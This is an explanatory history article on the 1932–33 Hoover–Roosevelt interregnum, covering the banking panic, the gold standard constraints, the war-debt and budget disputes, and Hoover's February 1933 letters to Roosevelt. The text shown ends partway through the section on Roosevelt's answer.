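# The Hoover–Roosevelt interregnum and the failure to coordinate in the banking crisis of early 1933

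## What was the interregnum, and who could do what during it?

The Hoover–Roosevelt interregnum was the 116 days between Franklin D. Roosevelt's election as president of the United States on 8 November 1932 and his inauguration on 4 March 1933. Herbert Hoover, whom Roosevelt had beaten, remained president throughout. The country was in the fourth winter of the Great Depression, and in the last three weeks its banking system broke down as depositors pulled cash out of the banks, holders of dollars drew gold out of the Federal Reserve, and state after state shut or restricted its banks. Hoover wanted Roosevelt to endorse policies that might calm the panic, but Roosevelt would not commit himself before he held office. No nationwide order on the banks came until the early hours of 6 March, a day and a half after Roosevelt became president.

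The word "interregnum" means a gap between reigns, which slightly overstates the situation, because the United States had a president throughout. Hoover could still sign orders, but he could not promise that they would remain in force after 4 March. Roosevelt could announce his plans but had no power to sign anything until then. Anyone deciding in February whether to leave money in a bank, or whether to keep holding dollars rather than gold, had to guess what both men intended.

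### Why the wait lasted until March

Presidential terms came to start on 4 March largely by chance. In September 1788 the Congress under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, resolved that the new federal government should begin work on the first Wednesday of the following March, which was the fourth. According to the Library of Congress' *Why March 4 used to be important in the United States* (2018), the delegates had broadly agreed on the dates by August and were mostly arguing about which city the government should meet in. An act of 1 March 1792 then made 4 March the start of every presidential term, according to the White House Historical Association's *The Origins of the March 4 Inauguration*.

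A gap of nearly four months made sense when news and legislators travelled by horse. The first Congress did not have enough members present to count the electoral votes until 6 April 1789, partly because of snow, and George Washington took his oath on 30 April. By 1932 Hoover could concede by telegram on election night. The states ratified the Twentieth Amendment, which moved the inauguration to 20 January, in January 1933, too late to shorten Roosevelt's wait.

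### The legal position

Hoover held all executive power until noon on 4 March. He could sign and veto bills, issue proclamations, appoint officials and command the armed forces, just as he could before the election. But he had lost political standing in the election, in which Roosevelt carried 42 of the 48 states. *The Hoover-Roosevelt Interregnum* (Andrews, 1951) puts Roosevelt's margin at almost seven million votes.

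Roosevelt had none of these powers. Herz and Shaw (2021), in *Transition Administration*, point out that the Constitution mentions the president-elect in its provisions on elections but not in those on governing. A president-elect cannot sign or veto a law, issue an executive order, appoint an officer or command the military. Modern presidents-elect do get government offices for their staff and access to sensitive information. Congress did not pass a statute on presidential transitions until 1963, so in 1932 only custom governed how an incoming president dealt with an outgoing one.

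Roosevelt was governor of New York until the turn of the year, when Herbert Lehman succeeded him. After that he held no public office, and Time called him "Citizen Roosevelt" in its report of his visit to the White House on 3 March. In a December letter to Hoover, quoted in Tax Notes, he had written that it would be unwise to accept an apparent joint responsibility when he was "wholly lacking in any attendant authority". This was hard to dispute as a statement of law, but he still had influence. Democratic leaders in Congress dropped tax plans that he disowned, and he needed no legal authority to make a public statement, which was most of what Hoover wanted from him.

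The Congress that met from 5 December to 4 March was also a lame duck, sitting after voters had chosen its successor. Herring (1933), in *Second Session of the Seventy-second Congress*, counted 158 members whom voters had just rejected. Democrats led the House by 219 to 209, and Republicans led the Senate by 48 to 47. A bill therefore had to pass two chambers led by different parties and, if Hoover vetoed it, win a two-thirds vote in each. Most banking legislation failed. In January the Senate passed a reform bill sponsored by Senator Carter Glass of Virginia, but the House banking committee never acted on it. The session's one substantive banking law was much narrower. It allowed nationally chartered banks to close whenever a state or local authority declared a bank holiday, which is a closure of banks by government order. Herring, writing within months of the session, thought that the times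 called for united action and that party politics had produced delay and obstruction.

Hoover could not turn to the Congress elected in November, because its members' terms did not begin until 4 March. Even then, they were not due to meet until December. *The 20th Amendment* (Howard, 2021) explains that under the old calendar, newly elected members waited thirteen months to take their seats unless a president summoned them early. Roosevelt summoned them for 9 March and signed the Emergency Banking Act that day. *That First Fireside Chat was All About the Banks* (Library of Congress, 2023) lists the act as the new Congress's first law.

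The remaining option was executive orders. A governor could declare a bank holiday within one state, as Michigan's did on 14 February. The proposed legal basis for a nationwide order was section 5 of the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 wartime law whose reach in peacetime was uncertain. The minutes of the Federal Reserve Board (1933) for 2 March contain a letter in which Hoover, with two days left in office, asked for advice on using that section to limit the use of coin and currency "to necessary purposes".

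### How a bank run works

Roosevelt explained plainly how a bank run works in his radio address of 12 March 1933, which the teaching site History Matters reproduces. A bank puts most of its deposits into bonds, mortgages and other loans, and keeps a small part as currency, enough for normal times. When a large share of depositors want their money at once, even the soundest bank cannot raise the cash, because it can sell good assets quickly only at panic prices.

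A run can ruin even a solvent bank. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100. It holds $10 in cash and loans that will bring in $95 if it can wait for borrowers to repay, so it is solvent with $5 to spare. Now every depositor asks for cash in the same week. The bank has to sell its loans immediately, to buyers who know it is desperate, and gets only $60 for them. With its $10 in cash, it can pay out $70. The depositors at the front of the queue get all their money, and those who hold the last $30 of claims get nothing.

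A depositor who believes her bank is sound still has good reason to run if she expects others to. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig formalised this in 1983. In their model, according to the Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), a rumour can start a run whether or not it is true, and the forced sales that follow may then bring the bank down. Their remedy is government deposit insurance. Insured depositors gain nothing by withdrawing first, so the run need never begin. The United States had no federal deposit insurance in early 1933, and depositors had seen many banks fail. According to History Matters, more than 9,000 banks had closed since 1929, with $2.5 billion in lost deposits.

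Even Hoover's own secretary, Theodore Joslin, told the president in the last days of February that he had taken his money out of his bank. Hoover asked him not to hoard it and suggested a safer bank, but Joslin kept the cash for the time being. He wrote in his diary, excerpted in the National Archives' *Passing of an Era*, that no bank would be really liquid until the panic was over. He also recorded the Treasury's estimate that $165 million had been hoarded the previous day alone. Over the whole panic, by the figures in Financial History (2023), currency in the public's hands rose about 35 per cent in a month, from an average of $5.36 billion in the six weeks to 8 February to $7.25 billion in the week to 8 March.

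### How gold limited the supply of dollars

A central bank can usually stop a run by lending the banks as much currency as their depositors demand. In 1933 the gold standard put a limit on that. Richardson, Komai and Gou, in *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, describe the two rules that mattered. The Federal Reserve had to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price of $20.67 an ounce, and it had to hold gold equal to 40 per cent of the value of the notes it issued. Bankers called anything above that minimum "free gold". If *G* is the value of the gold in the vaults and *N* the value of the notes in issue, then

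free gold = *G* − 0.4 × *N*.

When someone exchanges a dollar note for gold, *G* and *N* each fall by a dollar, and free gold falls by 60 cents. When a Reserve Bank lends a dollar of new notes to a bank facing a run, *N* rises by a dollar and free gold falls by 40 cents. (The formula leaves out the reserve that the Reserve Banks also had to keep against their deposits.) A depositor in Ohio who wanted paper money and an investor in Paris who wanted gold were therefore both drawing on the same stock of free gold.

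The investor in Paris had his own motive for swapping dollars for gold. The government could devalue the dollar by raising the dollar price of gold. If it raised the price by half, anyone who had swapped dollars for gold the day before would be 50 per cent richer in dollars, and anyone who had waited would have lost the chance. A rush to sell dollars before a devaluation is a run on the dollar. It has the same logic as a run on a bank, except that people have to guess at government policy. This difference mattered a good deal in 1933 because the policy would be Roosevelt's from 4 March.

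The Federal Reserve usually defended against gold losses by raising interest rates. Higher rates encouraged Americans to keep money in banks and foreigners to invest in the United States, which brought gold back to the vaults. But they also made borrowing more expensive in the middle of a depression.

### The Federal Reserve, the RFC and the officials

The Federal Reserve consisted of twelve regional Reserve Banks and a supervising Board in Washington. Each Reserve Bank kept its own gold and had to meet the 40 per cent rule on its own, so one could run short while others still had gold to spare. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) was the one exposed to this risk, because it met most of the demands for gold. New York City was also exposed to the domestic panic. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* notes that many banks elsewhere in the country kept balances with New York banks,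 and a bank in trouble would withdraw that money.

George Harrison had led the New York Fed since 1928. Eugene Meyer was governor of the Federal Reserve Board from September 1930 to 10 May 1933, according to Federal Reserve History's *Eugene I. Meyer*, so he served under both presidents. Neither man could close the country's banks. They could lend, advise and draft a proclamation, but it needed the president's signature.

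Many banks did not belong to the Federal Reserve System and could not borrow from it. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) existed largely to lend to them. Hoover signed the act creating it on 22 January 1932, after long urging from Meyer, who became its first chairman. It started with $500 million from the Treasury and raised another $1.5 billion by selling bonds. *Reconstruction Finance Corporation Act*, by Gou, Richardson and colleagues, describes its main task as lending to institutions that were solvent but short of cash. More than half of the country's banks eventually got direct help from it. But until March 1933 the RFC could not put new capital into a bank by buying its shares, and a loan was of little use to a bank whose assets were worth less than its debts. From August 1932 Congress also insisted on publishing the names of borrowers, which made bankers wary of applying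 because depositors might take a loan as a sign of weakness.

Ogden Mills was Hoover's Treasury secretary until the administration's last day. William Woodin, an industrialist and Roosevelt's choice to succeed Mills, took over on 4 March. Roosevelt's chief go-between in these weeks was Raymond Moley, a Columbia University professor who had advised him during the campaign and had no official post. Time reported that when the talk at the White House turned to the banks on the afternoon of 3 March, Hoover sent for Mills and Roosevelt sent for Moley.

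### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November 1932 | Roosevelt wins the election. |
| 22 November | Hoover and Roosevelt meet at the White House to discuss war debts, the money that European governments owed the United States from the First World War. |
| 5 December | The lame-duck Congress convenes. |
| 20 January 1933 | Hoover and Roosevelt meet for the second time. |
| 14 February | Michigan's governor closes the state's banks. |
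| 18 February | Roosevelt receives a letter from Hoover that presses him for commitments on the budget and the gold standard. |
| 1 March | Roosevelt replies. Harrison tells Meyer and Mills that the New York Fed's gold reserve has fallen below the legal minimum. |
| 2 March | Hoover asks the Federal Reserve Board for advice on emergency powers under the Trading with the Enemy Act. |
| 3 March | The New York Fed's directors ask the Board to urge a national bank holiday on Hoover. Roosevelt calls at the White House at 4 p.m. |
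| 4 March | All twelve Reserve Banks stay shut, and banks in 37 states are closed or limit withdrawals. Roosevelt takes the oath of office. |
| 6 March, 1 a.m. | Roosevelt issues Proclamation 2039, which suspends all banking in the United States. |

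## How did the talks on war debts and the budget go wrong between November and January?

On election night Hoover telegraphed Roosevelt to promise "every possible helpful effort", and Roosevelt replied in the same spirit the next day. Hoover's *Message Congratulating Franklin D. Roosevelt on His Victory in the Presidential Election* contains both telegrams. Hoover then asked for Roosevelt's help with the war debts and the federal budget, but got almost none of what he wanted. Two months after the election, he insisted on having a stenographer on the line when the two men spoke by telephone.

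### The debts and the telegram of 12 November

The United States had lent its wartime allies some $10 billion. The allies relied on German reparations to repay it, but by 1931 Germany could not pay. Andrews recounts that in June 1931 Hoover proposed a pause in both sets of payments, and that a year later, at Lausanne in Switzerland, Germany's creditors agreed to cut reparations by 90 per cent, but only if the United States reduced its own claims on them. American politicians were hostile to the idea. Both party platforms in 1932 opposed cancelling the debts, as did 253 of the 285 House members contacted by the Hearst newspapers.

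On 10 November, two days after the election, the British and French ambassadors called on Henry Stimson, Hoover's secretary of state. They wanted a review of the debts before the next instalments fell due on 15 December, when Britain would owe $95.6 million and France $19.3 million. Hoover, who was travelling back from California, telegraphed Roosevelt from Yuma, Arizona, on 12 November. He opposed cancellation but was willing to consider other forms of compensation, such as wider markets for American goods, and he wanted to talk with Roosevelt before going to Congress. Some twenty years later, Hoover wrote in *The Memoirs* that he could not act alone because no foreign government would settle with him unless it knew that Roosevelt approved.

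Roosevelt consulted his advisers for two days before accepting. He asked that the meeting be "wholly informal and personal" and added that responsibility for answering the debtors lay with those who currently held executive and legislative power. Hoover "did not like the ring of this".

The two men also disagreed about what the debts had to do with the Depression. Hoover thought that problems abroad were prolonging the slump, and that the way out was to reach agreements with the Europeans on debts, currencies and armaments. Roosevelt thought that its main causes were domestic, above all that Americans' purchasing power had not kept pace with production, and he wanted to start with measures at home. A proposal to begin foreign negotiations at once therefore favoured Hoover's programme, even when he presented it as a matter of procedure.

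### The meeting of 22 November

Time reported that Hoover, Mills, Roosevelt and Moley met in the Red Room of the White House. Hoover remembered Stimson being there too. Hoover talked about the debts for nearly an hour, then proposed that the debtors pay the December instalments. He would then ask Congress to revive the World War Debt Commission, the bipartisan body that had negotiated the original settlements, and Roosevelt would publicly approve. Hoover would appoint the presidential members with Roosevelt's approval, and the commission would make no commitments before 4 March without Roosevelt's consent. Hoover also wanted to choose, again with Roosevelt's approval, a delegation to the World Economic Conference, a planned international meeting on currencies and trade barriers. The debt talks and the conference would go forward together.

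Hoover, Mills and Stimson left believing that Roosevelt had agreed to everything. In Moley's version, which Andrews follows, Roosevelt agreed to much less. He accepted Hoover's four principles: the debts were genuine loans, the United States should deal with each debtor separately, it should consider each one's capacity to pay, and the debts were unrelated to German reparations. He also agreed that the debtors deserved a hearing, but said that Hoover already had the power to hear them and did not need a commission, which visibly annoyed Hoover and Mills.

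Evidence from the time fits Moley's version better. *Must Be Paid*, a cable from Washington printed in a New Zealand newspaper, cites a source close to Roosevelt as saying that Roosevelt had made no commitments and had barely joined in the discussion. The source had an obvious interest in saying so. But Hoover's *White House Statement About a Meeting With President-Elect Roosevelt* (1932), issued on the day of the meeting, is also cautious for a president who thought he had just won every point. It says only that "progress has been made".

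The misunderstanding came to light within a day. Hoover expected Roosevelt to tell the Democratic leaders in Congress that he approved of the commission. When Hoover met them on 23 November, they had not heard this and told him they would oppose the commission. According to *Must Be Paid*, Roosevelt did discuss war debts with a group of Democratic leaders after the White House meeting, so he could have asked them to support the commission if he wanted it. Mills then tried to see Roosevelt to agree the wording of two matching press statements, and Moley told him to go ahead and publish. Roosevelt's own statement endorsed the four principles, preferred ordinary diplomatic channels to a commission and repeated that the matter was Hoover's responsibility. He told reporters that it was "not his baby". The *Baltimore Sun* replied that the baby might soon be an "unruly stepchild" living under his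 roof, and most of the leading newspapers that commented took Hoover's side.

Hoover always maintained that the commission needed Roosevelt's approval, because a Democratic House would do nothing without it. He was probably right, but it is less clear that Roosevelt's approval would have been enough. Congress had rejected the same commission a year earlier, when Roosevelt was governor of New York and had no say in the matter. *A True Prophecy*, another cable in the New Zealand press, reports from early December that Republican and Democratic leaders alike opposed deferring the payments. They could have opposed deferral and still accepted talks, and Hoover himself wanted the December instalments paid, but it was a poor time to propose a commission to renegotiate the debts.

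On 15 December Britain and five smaller debtors paid $98.7 million of the roughly $125 million due, but France paid nothing. Hoover blamed a press dispatch from Warm Springs, Georgia, where Roosevelt was staying. It reported the president-elect as saying that the United States could open negotiations even with countries that had not paid. According to Andrews, the obstacle was the French parliament, and Édouard Herriot's government fell when he tried to persuade parliament to pay.

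### The December letters

Hoover tried again two days later. The *Exchange of Letters between President Hoover and President-Elect Roosevelt* (1932) contains four messages, all sent between 17 and 21 December.

In the first, Hoover asked Roosevelt to join him in choosing a delegation immediately. It would include members of Congress, and perhaps some of the Americans already working on the disarmament conference in Geneva, so that the same people could consider debts, economic questions and arms together. He accepted that the delegates could not reach conclusions before 4 March, but argued that if they started immediately, they would know the subject by the inauguration.

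Roosevelt answered on 19 December by separating the three topics. He was content for Hoover to carry on with disarmament. On debts, he said that Hoover had full authority to make preliminary inquiries, through diplomats or special agents, provided that they gathered facts and did not fix policies binding on the next administration. He wanted to leave the final agenda of the economic conference and the choice of delegates until he was in office. He also declined to help choose them in the meantime, because they would need almost daily direction from the president, who until March was Hoover. Roosevelt objected that he would share responsibility without having authority.

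Without waiting for this reply, Hoover sent Congress a message that same day calling for cooperation with the president-elect on debts, the conference and disarmament, so Roosevelt was now answering a public appeal as well as a private one.

On 20 December Hoover wrote that Roosevelt had misread him. He said he was proposing "the machinery" for reaching solutions, not the solutions themselves, and did not intend to commit the new administration to any policy. He invited Roosevelt to send someone he trusted to sit with the outgoing administration's senior officials, and suggested the industrialist Owen D. Young or Edward House, who had been Woodrow Wilson's closest adviser.

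By this stage Hoover and Roosevelt both wanted exploratory work to start, and both said it should bind nobody. They disagreed about whether a representative of Roosevelt should take part, and on 21 December Roosevelt refused to send one. He wrote that the debtor governments might treat his participation as a commitment, "moral even though not legal", and would assume that anyone as eminent as Young or House had come to discuss policy. He proposed that Hoover appoint his own representatives and announce that they could not bind the government. He said he would be glad to receive their findings and opinions and to consult freely with Hoover until March.

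Hoover thought this offer worthless. He already had technical experts preparing for the conference, and he saw no use in appointing more people unless Roosevelt took part. On 22 December he gave the whole correspondence to the press, with a short statement that Roosevelt thought it undesirable to agree to "cooperative action" and that Hoover would respect his wishes. Some of it had already leaked, and Hoover blamed Roosevelt's side in Albany for hostile stories about it. Roosevelt replied publicly that he had proposed a way to cooperate, which Hoover was free to accept or reject.

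### Was it only machinery?

The practical part of Hoover's argument was sound. The debts were complicated, Roosevelt and Moley were new to them, and someone who had spent ten weeks working with the officials would have been more useful on 4 March than someone starting that day. Hoover also gave Roosevelt real control over who that person would be.

But the choice of negotiators was partly a choice of policy, because a joint delegation would have linked debts to the economic conference, as Hoover wanted, before the talks began. Roosevelt objected to having the same people handle both because, as Andrews explains, he expected the debtors to demand debt relief in exchange for trade and currency agreements that would benefit them anyway. Hoover also expected the subjects to be traded against each other, but he wanted them connected because he thought the United States was entitled to some cooperation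 on currencies in return for concessions on debt.

Hoover's memoirs weaken his case further. He recalled that he was setting up machinery "by which confidence could be sustained", and that a united front abroad was vital. A delegation that only gathered facts would save time but do little for confidence. Businesses and foreign governments would feel reassured only if they took Roosevelt's participation as a sign of what he would do after 4 March, and Roosevelt said he wanted to avoid that inference.

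Some evidence also suggests that foreign observers would have drawn this inference. *Free Hand Wanted*, a cable from London dated 22 December, describes British disappointment at Roosevelt's refusal, which lifted when reports arrived that he had chosen Young and the financier Bernard Baruch as his advisers. London took this as a decision to follow a definite line of policy. If London read that much into a rumour about advisers, it would have read more into a formal delegation. Hoover's story about the Warm Springs dispatch supports the same conclusion, if he was right about its effect in Paris. It also shows the limits of Roosevelt's caution, because other governments would read policy into his remarks whether or not he sent a delegate.

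### How far did the lack of authority explain Roosevelt's refusal?

Roosevelt was right that he could not direct Hoover's delegates. But he did not have to be in office to state a policy, name an observer or tell a foreign government what to expect, and within a month he had done something close to all three.

On 26 and 27 December Roosevelt met Norman Davis, an American delegate to the disarmament conference who was also helping to organise the economic one. Davis persuaded him to let two experts Hoover had chosen, Edmund Day and John Williams, represent the United States on the economic conference's preparatory committee. Roosevelt had refused a similar proposal a week earlier, but these men were less famous and nobody presented them as his spokesmen. Andrews thought it a poor arrangement, because neither expert knew the new administration's programme and Roosevelt could disown their work.

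In January Roosevelt went much further on Asia. Japan had seized Manchuria from China in 1931, and Stimson refused to recognise the conquest. On 9 January Stimson spent six or seven hours with Roosevelt at his home in Hyde Park, New York, and found him in broad agreement. Two days later Roosevelt endorsed Hoover's request to Congress for power to embargo arms shipments, and on 17 January he declared publicly that American policy must uphold "the sanctity of international treaties". Foreign governments could take that as a commitment, though he had no more authority to make one than he'd had in December. He acted differently this time because he agreed with Stimson about Manchuria, whereas he disagreed with Hoover about how to end the Depression. The constitutional argument was a good reason not to share in decisions he could not control, but he used it selectively.

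Without Roosevelt's help, Hoover would have had to negotiate alone, which he dismissed as futile because nobody would bargain seriously with a "disappearing administration". The British ambassador, Sir Ronald Lindsay, did ask for the debts to be reconsidered before 4 March. But Hoover needed Congress to approve any change in the terms, so he could have offered Lindsay little more than a conversation.

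### The farm bill

Roosevelt also made a request at the meeting on 22 November. He told Hoover that if the lame-duck Congress passed the kind of farm relief bill he wanted, and Hoover signed it, he might not need to call a special session in the spring. The idea had support in Congress, including from some Republicans, but Hoover made clear that he would not sign.

Historians give this exchange much less attention than the debt letters, although Hoover was doing what he later criticised in Roosevelt. Each man wanted the other's backing for a programme the other thought mistaken. Hoover's refusal also had a more direct effect than Roosevelt's, since Hoover could enact a farm bill and Roosevelt could not settle a debt. By mid-January, the Taranaki Daily News' *Sales Tax Recommended* (1933) reported the view that farm relief was unlikely to pass before the inauguration.

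### The sales tax and the income tax

The budget was harder for Roosevelt to explain, because here his influence stopped legislation. Tax receipts had fallen and the government was running a large deficit. Early in December Hoover met John Nance Garner, the Speaker of the House and vice-president-elect, and Joseph Robinson, the Democratic leader in the Senate. According to Hoover, they agreed to support spending cuts and a manufacturers' sales tax that would exempt food and cheaper clothing. Hoover argued that this would suit Roosevelt, who could begin his term with an unpopular job already done. Tax Notes reports that Garner promised only to let the House vote on the tax and did not embrace it.

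Garner and Robinson took the plan to Roosevelt's house in New York. According to Garner's authorised biographer, whom Hoover quotes, they told reporters about the agreement as they left, and Roosevelt indicated that he did not disapprove. But at the end of December Roosevelt let it be known that the idea of a sales tax horrified him. Garner had to go back to Hoover and admit that he could not keep his word, because trying to pass anything Roosevelt opposed was a waste of time. Pickard's *News Review of Current Events the World Over* (1933) reported that Roosevelt had "killed" the tax for the session.

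An authorised biography of Garner is not a neutral source for this, and Tax Notes leaves open whether Roosevelt had told Garner one thing and the public another. Still, it was the second time in a few weeks that experienced politicians had left a conversation with Roosevelt sure they had his agreement and then found that they did not.

On the night of 5 January Roosevelt met the Democratic leaders to find another way to balance the budget. Gisborne Times' *Balancing Budget* (1933) lists what they agreed: higher income taxes, a tax on beer, an extended tax on petrol and another $100 million of spending cuts. They believed these measures would spare Congress an extra session in the spring. The income tax increases would have fallen mainly on the lower brackets, and the leaders also talked of cutting exemptions, so people with fairly modest incomes would have paid more. Liberals protested. Roosevelt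 first sent Henry Rainey, who was to succeed Garner as Speaker, to cast doubt on the plan, and then issued his own statement against it. Tax Notes calls this duplicitous, because everyone knew how closely he had been involved.

On 17 January, Hoover again asked Congress for spending cuts and new revenue, in his *Special Message to the Congress on Federal Expenditures and Revenues* (1933), without success. He concluded that Roosevelt "intended to dictate the conduct of Congress" while claiming to have no standing on the debts.

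The charge of inconsistency is fair if Roosevelt is judged by the reason he gave, that he had no responsibility for the government before 4 March. By that reasoning, he should have stayed out of the tax question as well as the debt commission. His conduct makes more sense if he wanted to enter office with as few commitments as possible. He blocked both the debt commission in December and the sales tax in January, which would have tied him to Hoover's programme after the inauguration.

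However, Hoover probably overestimated what Roosevelt could get Congress to do. On 5 December, a measure to repeal Prohibition, a central promise of the Democratic platform, fell six votes short in the House. Eleven Democrats who had lost re-election voted against it. Roosevelt could stop a bill by letting Democrats know he disliked it, but getting one through the lame-duck Congress was much harder.

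### The meeting of 20 January

After the row over the letters, Stimson did most to get Hoover and Roosevelt talking again. Hoover had opposed Stimson's visit to Hyde Park and agreed to it only on 4 January, on condition that Roosevelt ask him first. Roosevelt did not want to look uncooperative, so he then telephoned Hoover to arrange a second meeting. Hoover wanted a stenographer for this call.

After Britain paid in December, Roosevelt came to think its request for a review "not wholly unreasonable". He still insisted that his own appointees conduct any negotiation, after 4 March, and that they keep the debts separate from the economic conference. On 20 January he and Hoover met at the White House for an hour and a half, with Stimson, Mills, Davis and Moley. According to the agreed text, in Hoover's second *White House Statement About a Meeting With President-Elect Roosevelt* (1933), the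 incoming administration would be glad to receive a British representative early in March to discuss the debts. World economic problems had to be discussed "at the same time", so Britain should send representatives for that purpose too.

This was the only substantial public agreement between the two men during the interregnum, and it postponed the negotiations until Hoover had left office. But it left their old disagreement unresolved. "At the same time" could mean that Roosevelt had accepted Hoover's link between debts and currencies, or merely that two sets of talks would take place in the same month. When Stimson drafted the message to the British that afternoon, Moley thought he had put the link back in, and suspected him of trying to slip it past Roosevelt, who was hurrying to leave Washington. Moley and Stimson argued bitterly before settling on a version in which Roosevelt would receive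 someone to discuss the debts and would "also" receive people to discuss economic questions. The only detailed account of this quarrel is Moley's, so Stimson's motives are uncertain.

Hoover had held a low opinion of Roosevelt since November, when he told Stimson that he had spent the first meeting with Roosevelt educating a "very ignorant" but "well-meaning young man". (Roosevelt was 50, eight years younger than Hoover.) By January Hoover also thought him unreliable, and could point to the debt commission and the sales tax as evidence. Roosevelt and Moley had come to the first meeting suspecting a trap, and the publication of the letters and the argument over Stimson's draft gave them more reason to look for one in whatever Hoover sent them.

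Stimson was the exception. "We do pretty good teamwork, don't we?" Roosevelt said to him on 19 January. But Stimson handled foreign affairs, and nobody played the same part for the banks. Roosevelt offered the Treasury to Carter Glass that week, and Glass took a month to refuse. Mills had no successor to talk to until Roosevelt turned to Woodin in the second half of February, and when Hoover wanted to raise the banking crisis, he wrote to Roosevelt directly.

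## What did Hoover ask Roosevelt to declare in February, and why did Roosevelt refuse?

Hoover first tried to reach Roosevelt about the banks on 6 February, two days after Roosevelt had left on a yachting trip with Vincent Astor. Roosevelt's aides replied that he would take up such matters when he returned. By 17 February, when Hoover wrote to him by hand, Michigan's governor had closed the state's banks, and a gunman in Miami had shot at Roosevelt and fatally wounded the mayor of Chicago. Hoover later called this his letter of the 18th. He had the Secret Service deliver it because a leak would "only feed the fire".

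Hoover wanted Roosevelt to make a public declaration about the new administration's policies. Roosevelt never did, and he did not send a written answer until 1 March. Hoover thought frightened people were running on mostly sound banks, and that the right promise would calm them. Roosevelt thought very few banks could repay their depositors in full, which a promise would not change.

### Hoover's diagnosis and his requests

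Hoover (1933), in *Letter from Herbert Hoover to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, told Roosevelt that "the major difficulty is the state of the public mind". Some hesitation after an election was natural, he wrote, but bad news since November had turned it into general alarm. The House had failed to balance the budget, and people were talking openly of inflation. Congress had published the names of RFC borrowers and had not passed the banking and bankruptcy bills. Some people were proposing that Congress give up part of its constitutional role, which had started a "chatter about dictatorship".

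The result was hoarding, bank failures and gold leaving the country, much as in late 1931 and the spring of 1932. Hoover had seen confidence return after both episodes, and he inferred that it could return again if someone removed the cause of the fear. People feared what would happen after 4 March, so only Roosevelt could do that.

He asked for four things:

- a promise of "no tampering or inflation of the currency", which in practice meant keeping gold at $20.67 an ounce
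- a promise to balance the budget, with new taxes if necessary
- a promise not to exhaust the government's credit by selling too many bonds
- a word to the Democratic leaders to stop publishing RFC loans.

Moley thought the tone of the letter "truly extraordinary". In his 1939 memoir, quoted by Andrews, he complained that Roosevelt was being asked to accept Hoover's account of the Depression, which Roosevelt had spent the campaign attacking. He also complained that Hoover assumed Roosevelt could reassure the country with optimistic statements when Hoover himself had repeatedly failed to.

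The complaint about optimistic statements is a little unfair, because Hoover was now asking for policy commitments from a man who would soon have the votes in Congress to keep them. Such commitments might carry more weight than another forecast of recovery. But Moley was right that Hoover's remedy followed from his diagnosis. If fear of Democratic policies had caused the panic, the cure was for the Democrats to renounce those policies. According to Andrews, Hoover's demand for a balanced budget also sounded slightly hypocritical to Roosevelt, because the national debt had grown by $3.6 billion since March 1929.

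### How much of the New Deal would Roosevelt have given up?

On 20 February, Hoover wrote to David Reed, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, that if Roosevelt made these declarations, "he will have ratified the whole major program of the Republican Administration", and that this meant "the abandonment of 90%" of the New Deal. Andrews takes this wording from *The Hoover Administration*, a documentary history published in 1936 by William Starr Myers and Walter Newton. Newton had been one of Hoover's secretaries, so there is little reason to doubt the text.

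In his memoirs, Hoover printed what he called the "pertinent parts" of the letter to Reed but left out the admission about the New Deal. His extract resumes with the next sentence, a warning that the Democrats would otherwise risk a "complete financial debacle" and bear the responsibility for it. He referred readers to Myers and Newton for the full text. He also explained that Reed had wanted a note to show to Democratic senators. That makes the admission a strange thing to have written, because any Democrat who read it would have concluded that Hoover was using the panic to reverse the election.

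Hoover may well have seen no conflict between trying to stop the panic and asking Roosevelt to drop his programme, because he believed the programme was frightening people out of the banks. He had told Roosevelt only that he wanted a statement on "two or three policies", but his letter to Reed proves that he knew how much he was asking for. The letter does not prove that he was insincere about the danger.

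On 21 February Hoover set out his case to Simeon Fess, a Republican senator from Ohio, at greater length and much more bluntly than he had to Roosevelt. "Fear for the policies of the new administration has gripped the country," he wrote, and he denied that there was any lack of resources, currency or credit (Hoover 1933, *Letter from Herbert Hoover to Simeon Fess*). He also gave examples of the borrowing he objected to: bills to make the federal government responsible for billions of dollars of mortgages, to lend cities money for public works, and to develop the Tennessee valley. Roosevelt and the new Congress had enacted a version of each by mid-June.

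Hoover divided the time since mid-1931 into five periods to show that policy was driving the fear. Financial collapse in Europe brought hoarding and bank failures in late 1931. Confidence returned for two or three months after Congress approved his emergency measures in February 1932. It fell again from April to July, while House Democrats promoted inflation and large public works, and recovered from July to October, after Congress adjourned. The last period began just before the election, when the result became clear, and was still going on.

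The summer recovery was real. History News Network's *When Herbert Hoover Ended the Great Depression. (No, I'm Not Kidding)*, a defence of Hoover, reports that industrial production rose 15 per cent in the third quarter of 1932. But Hoover chose where each of his periods began and ended, and a recovery that stalled around the time of the election could have stalled for other reasons. Banks had been failing in large numbers since 1930, long before fear of the New Deal could have been a cause.

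Hoover also sent Fess a covering note, which appears in *President Herbert Hoover's Letters to Senator Simeon Fess* (1933), asking him to keep the letter private unless Democratic leaders later tried to "mislead the American people" about the origins of the crisis. Within days of appealing to Roosevelt, and before he had any reply, Hoover was preparing a defence for later use. He was thinking about who would get the blame, as his supporters accuse Roosevelt of doing.

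History News Network also argues that, apart from secrecy for RFC loans, Hoover asked for nothing that Roosevelt and the Democratic platform had not already promised. This is hard to reconcile with Hoover's own estimate of 90 per cent, but both claims are partly right. Roosevelt had campaigned for a balanced budget and had quoted the platform's promise of "a sound currency to be preserved at all hazards", but, as Andrews notes, he never said that a sound currency meant the existing price of gold. Each wing of the Democratic party could interpret these promises in its own way, and Hoover wanted Roosevelt to commit to Hoover's interpretation.

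The figure of 90 per cent was an exaggeration, however. Several important New Deal laws, including the Securities Act and the banking act that created deposit insurance, needed neither devaluation nor heavy borrowing. The pledges Hoover wanted would have ruled out most of the spending and the monetary experiments but left Roosevelt free to regulate.

### Roosevelt's answer

Hoover wrote again on 28 February, having heard nothing. In this letter, found in *Hoover - Roosevelt Exchanges*, he repeated that a declaration "even now" would help, but said his main purpose was to urge Roosevelt to call the new Congress into session quickly after 4 March. He argued that this Congress would have a majority that agreed with the president and could act fast, and that there were "contingencies in which immediate action may be absolutely essential".

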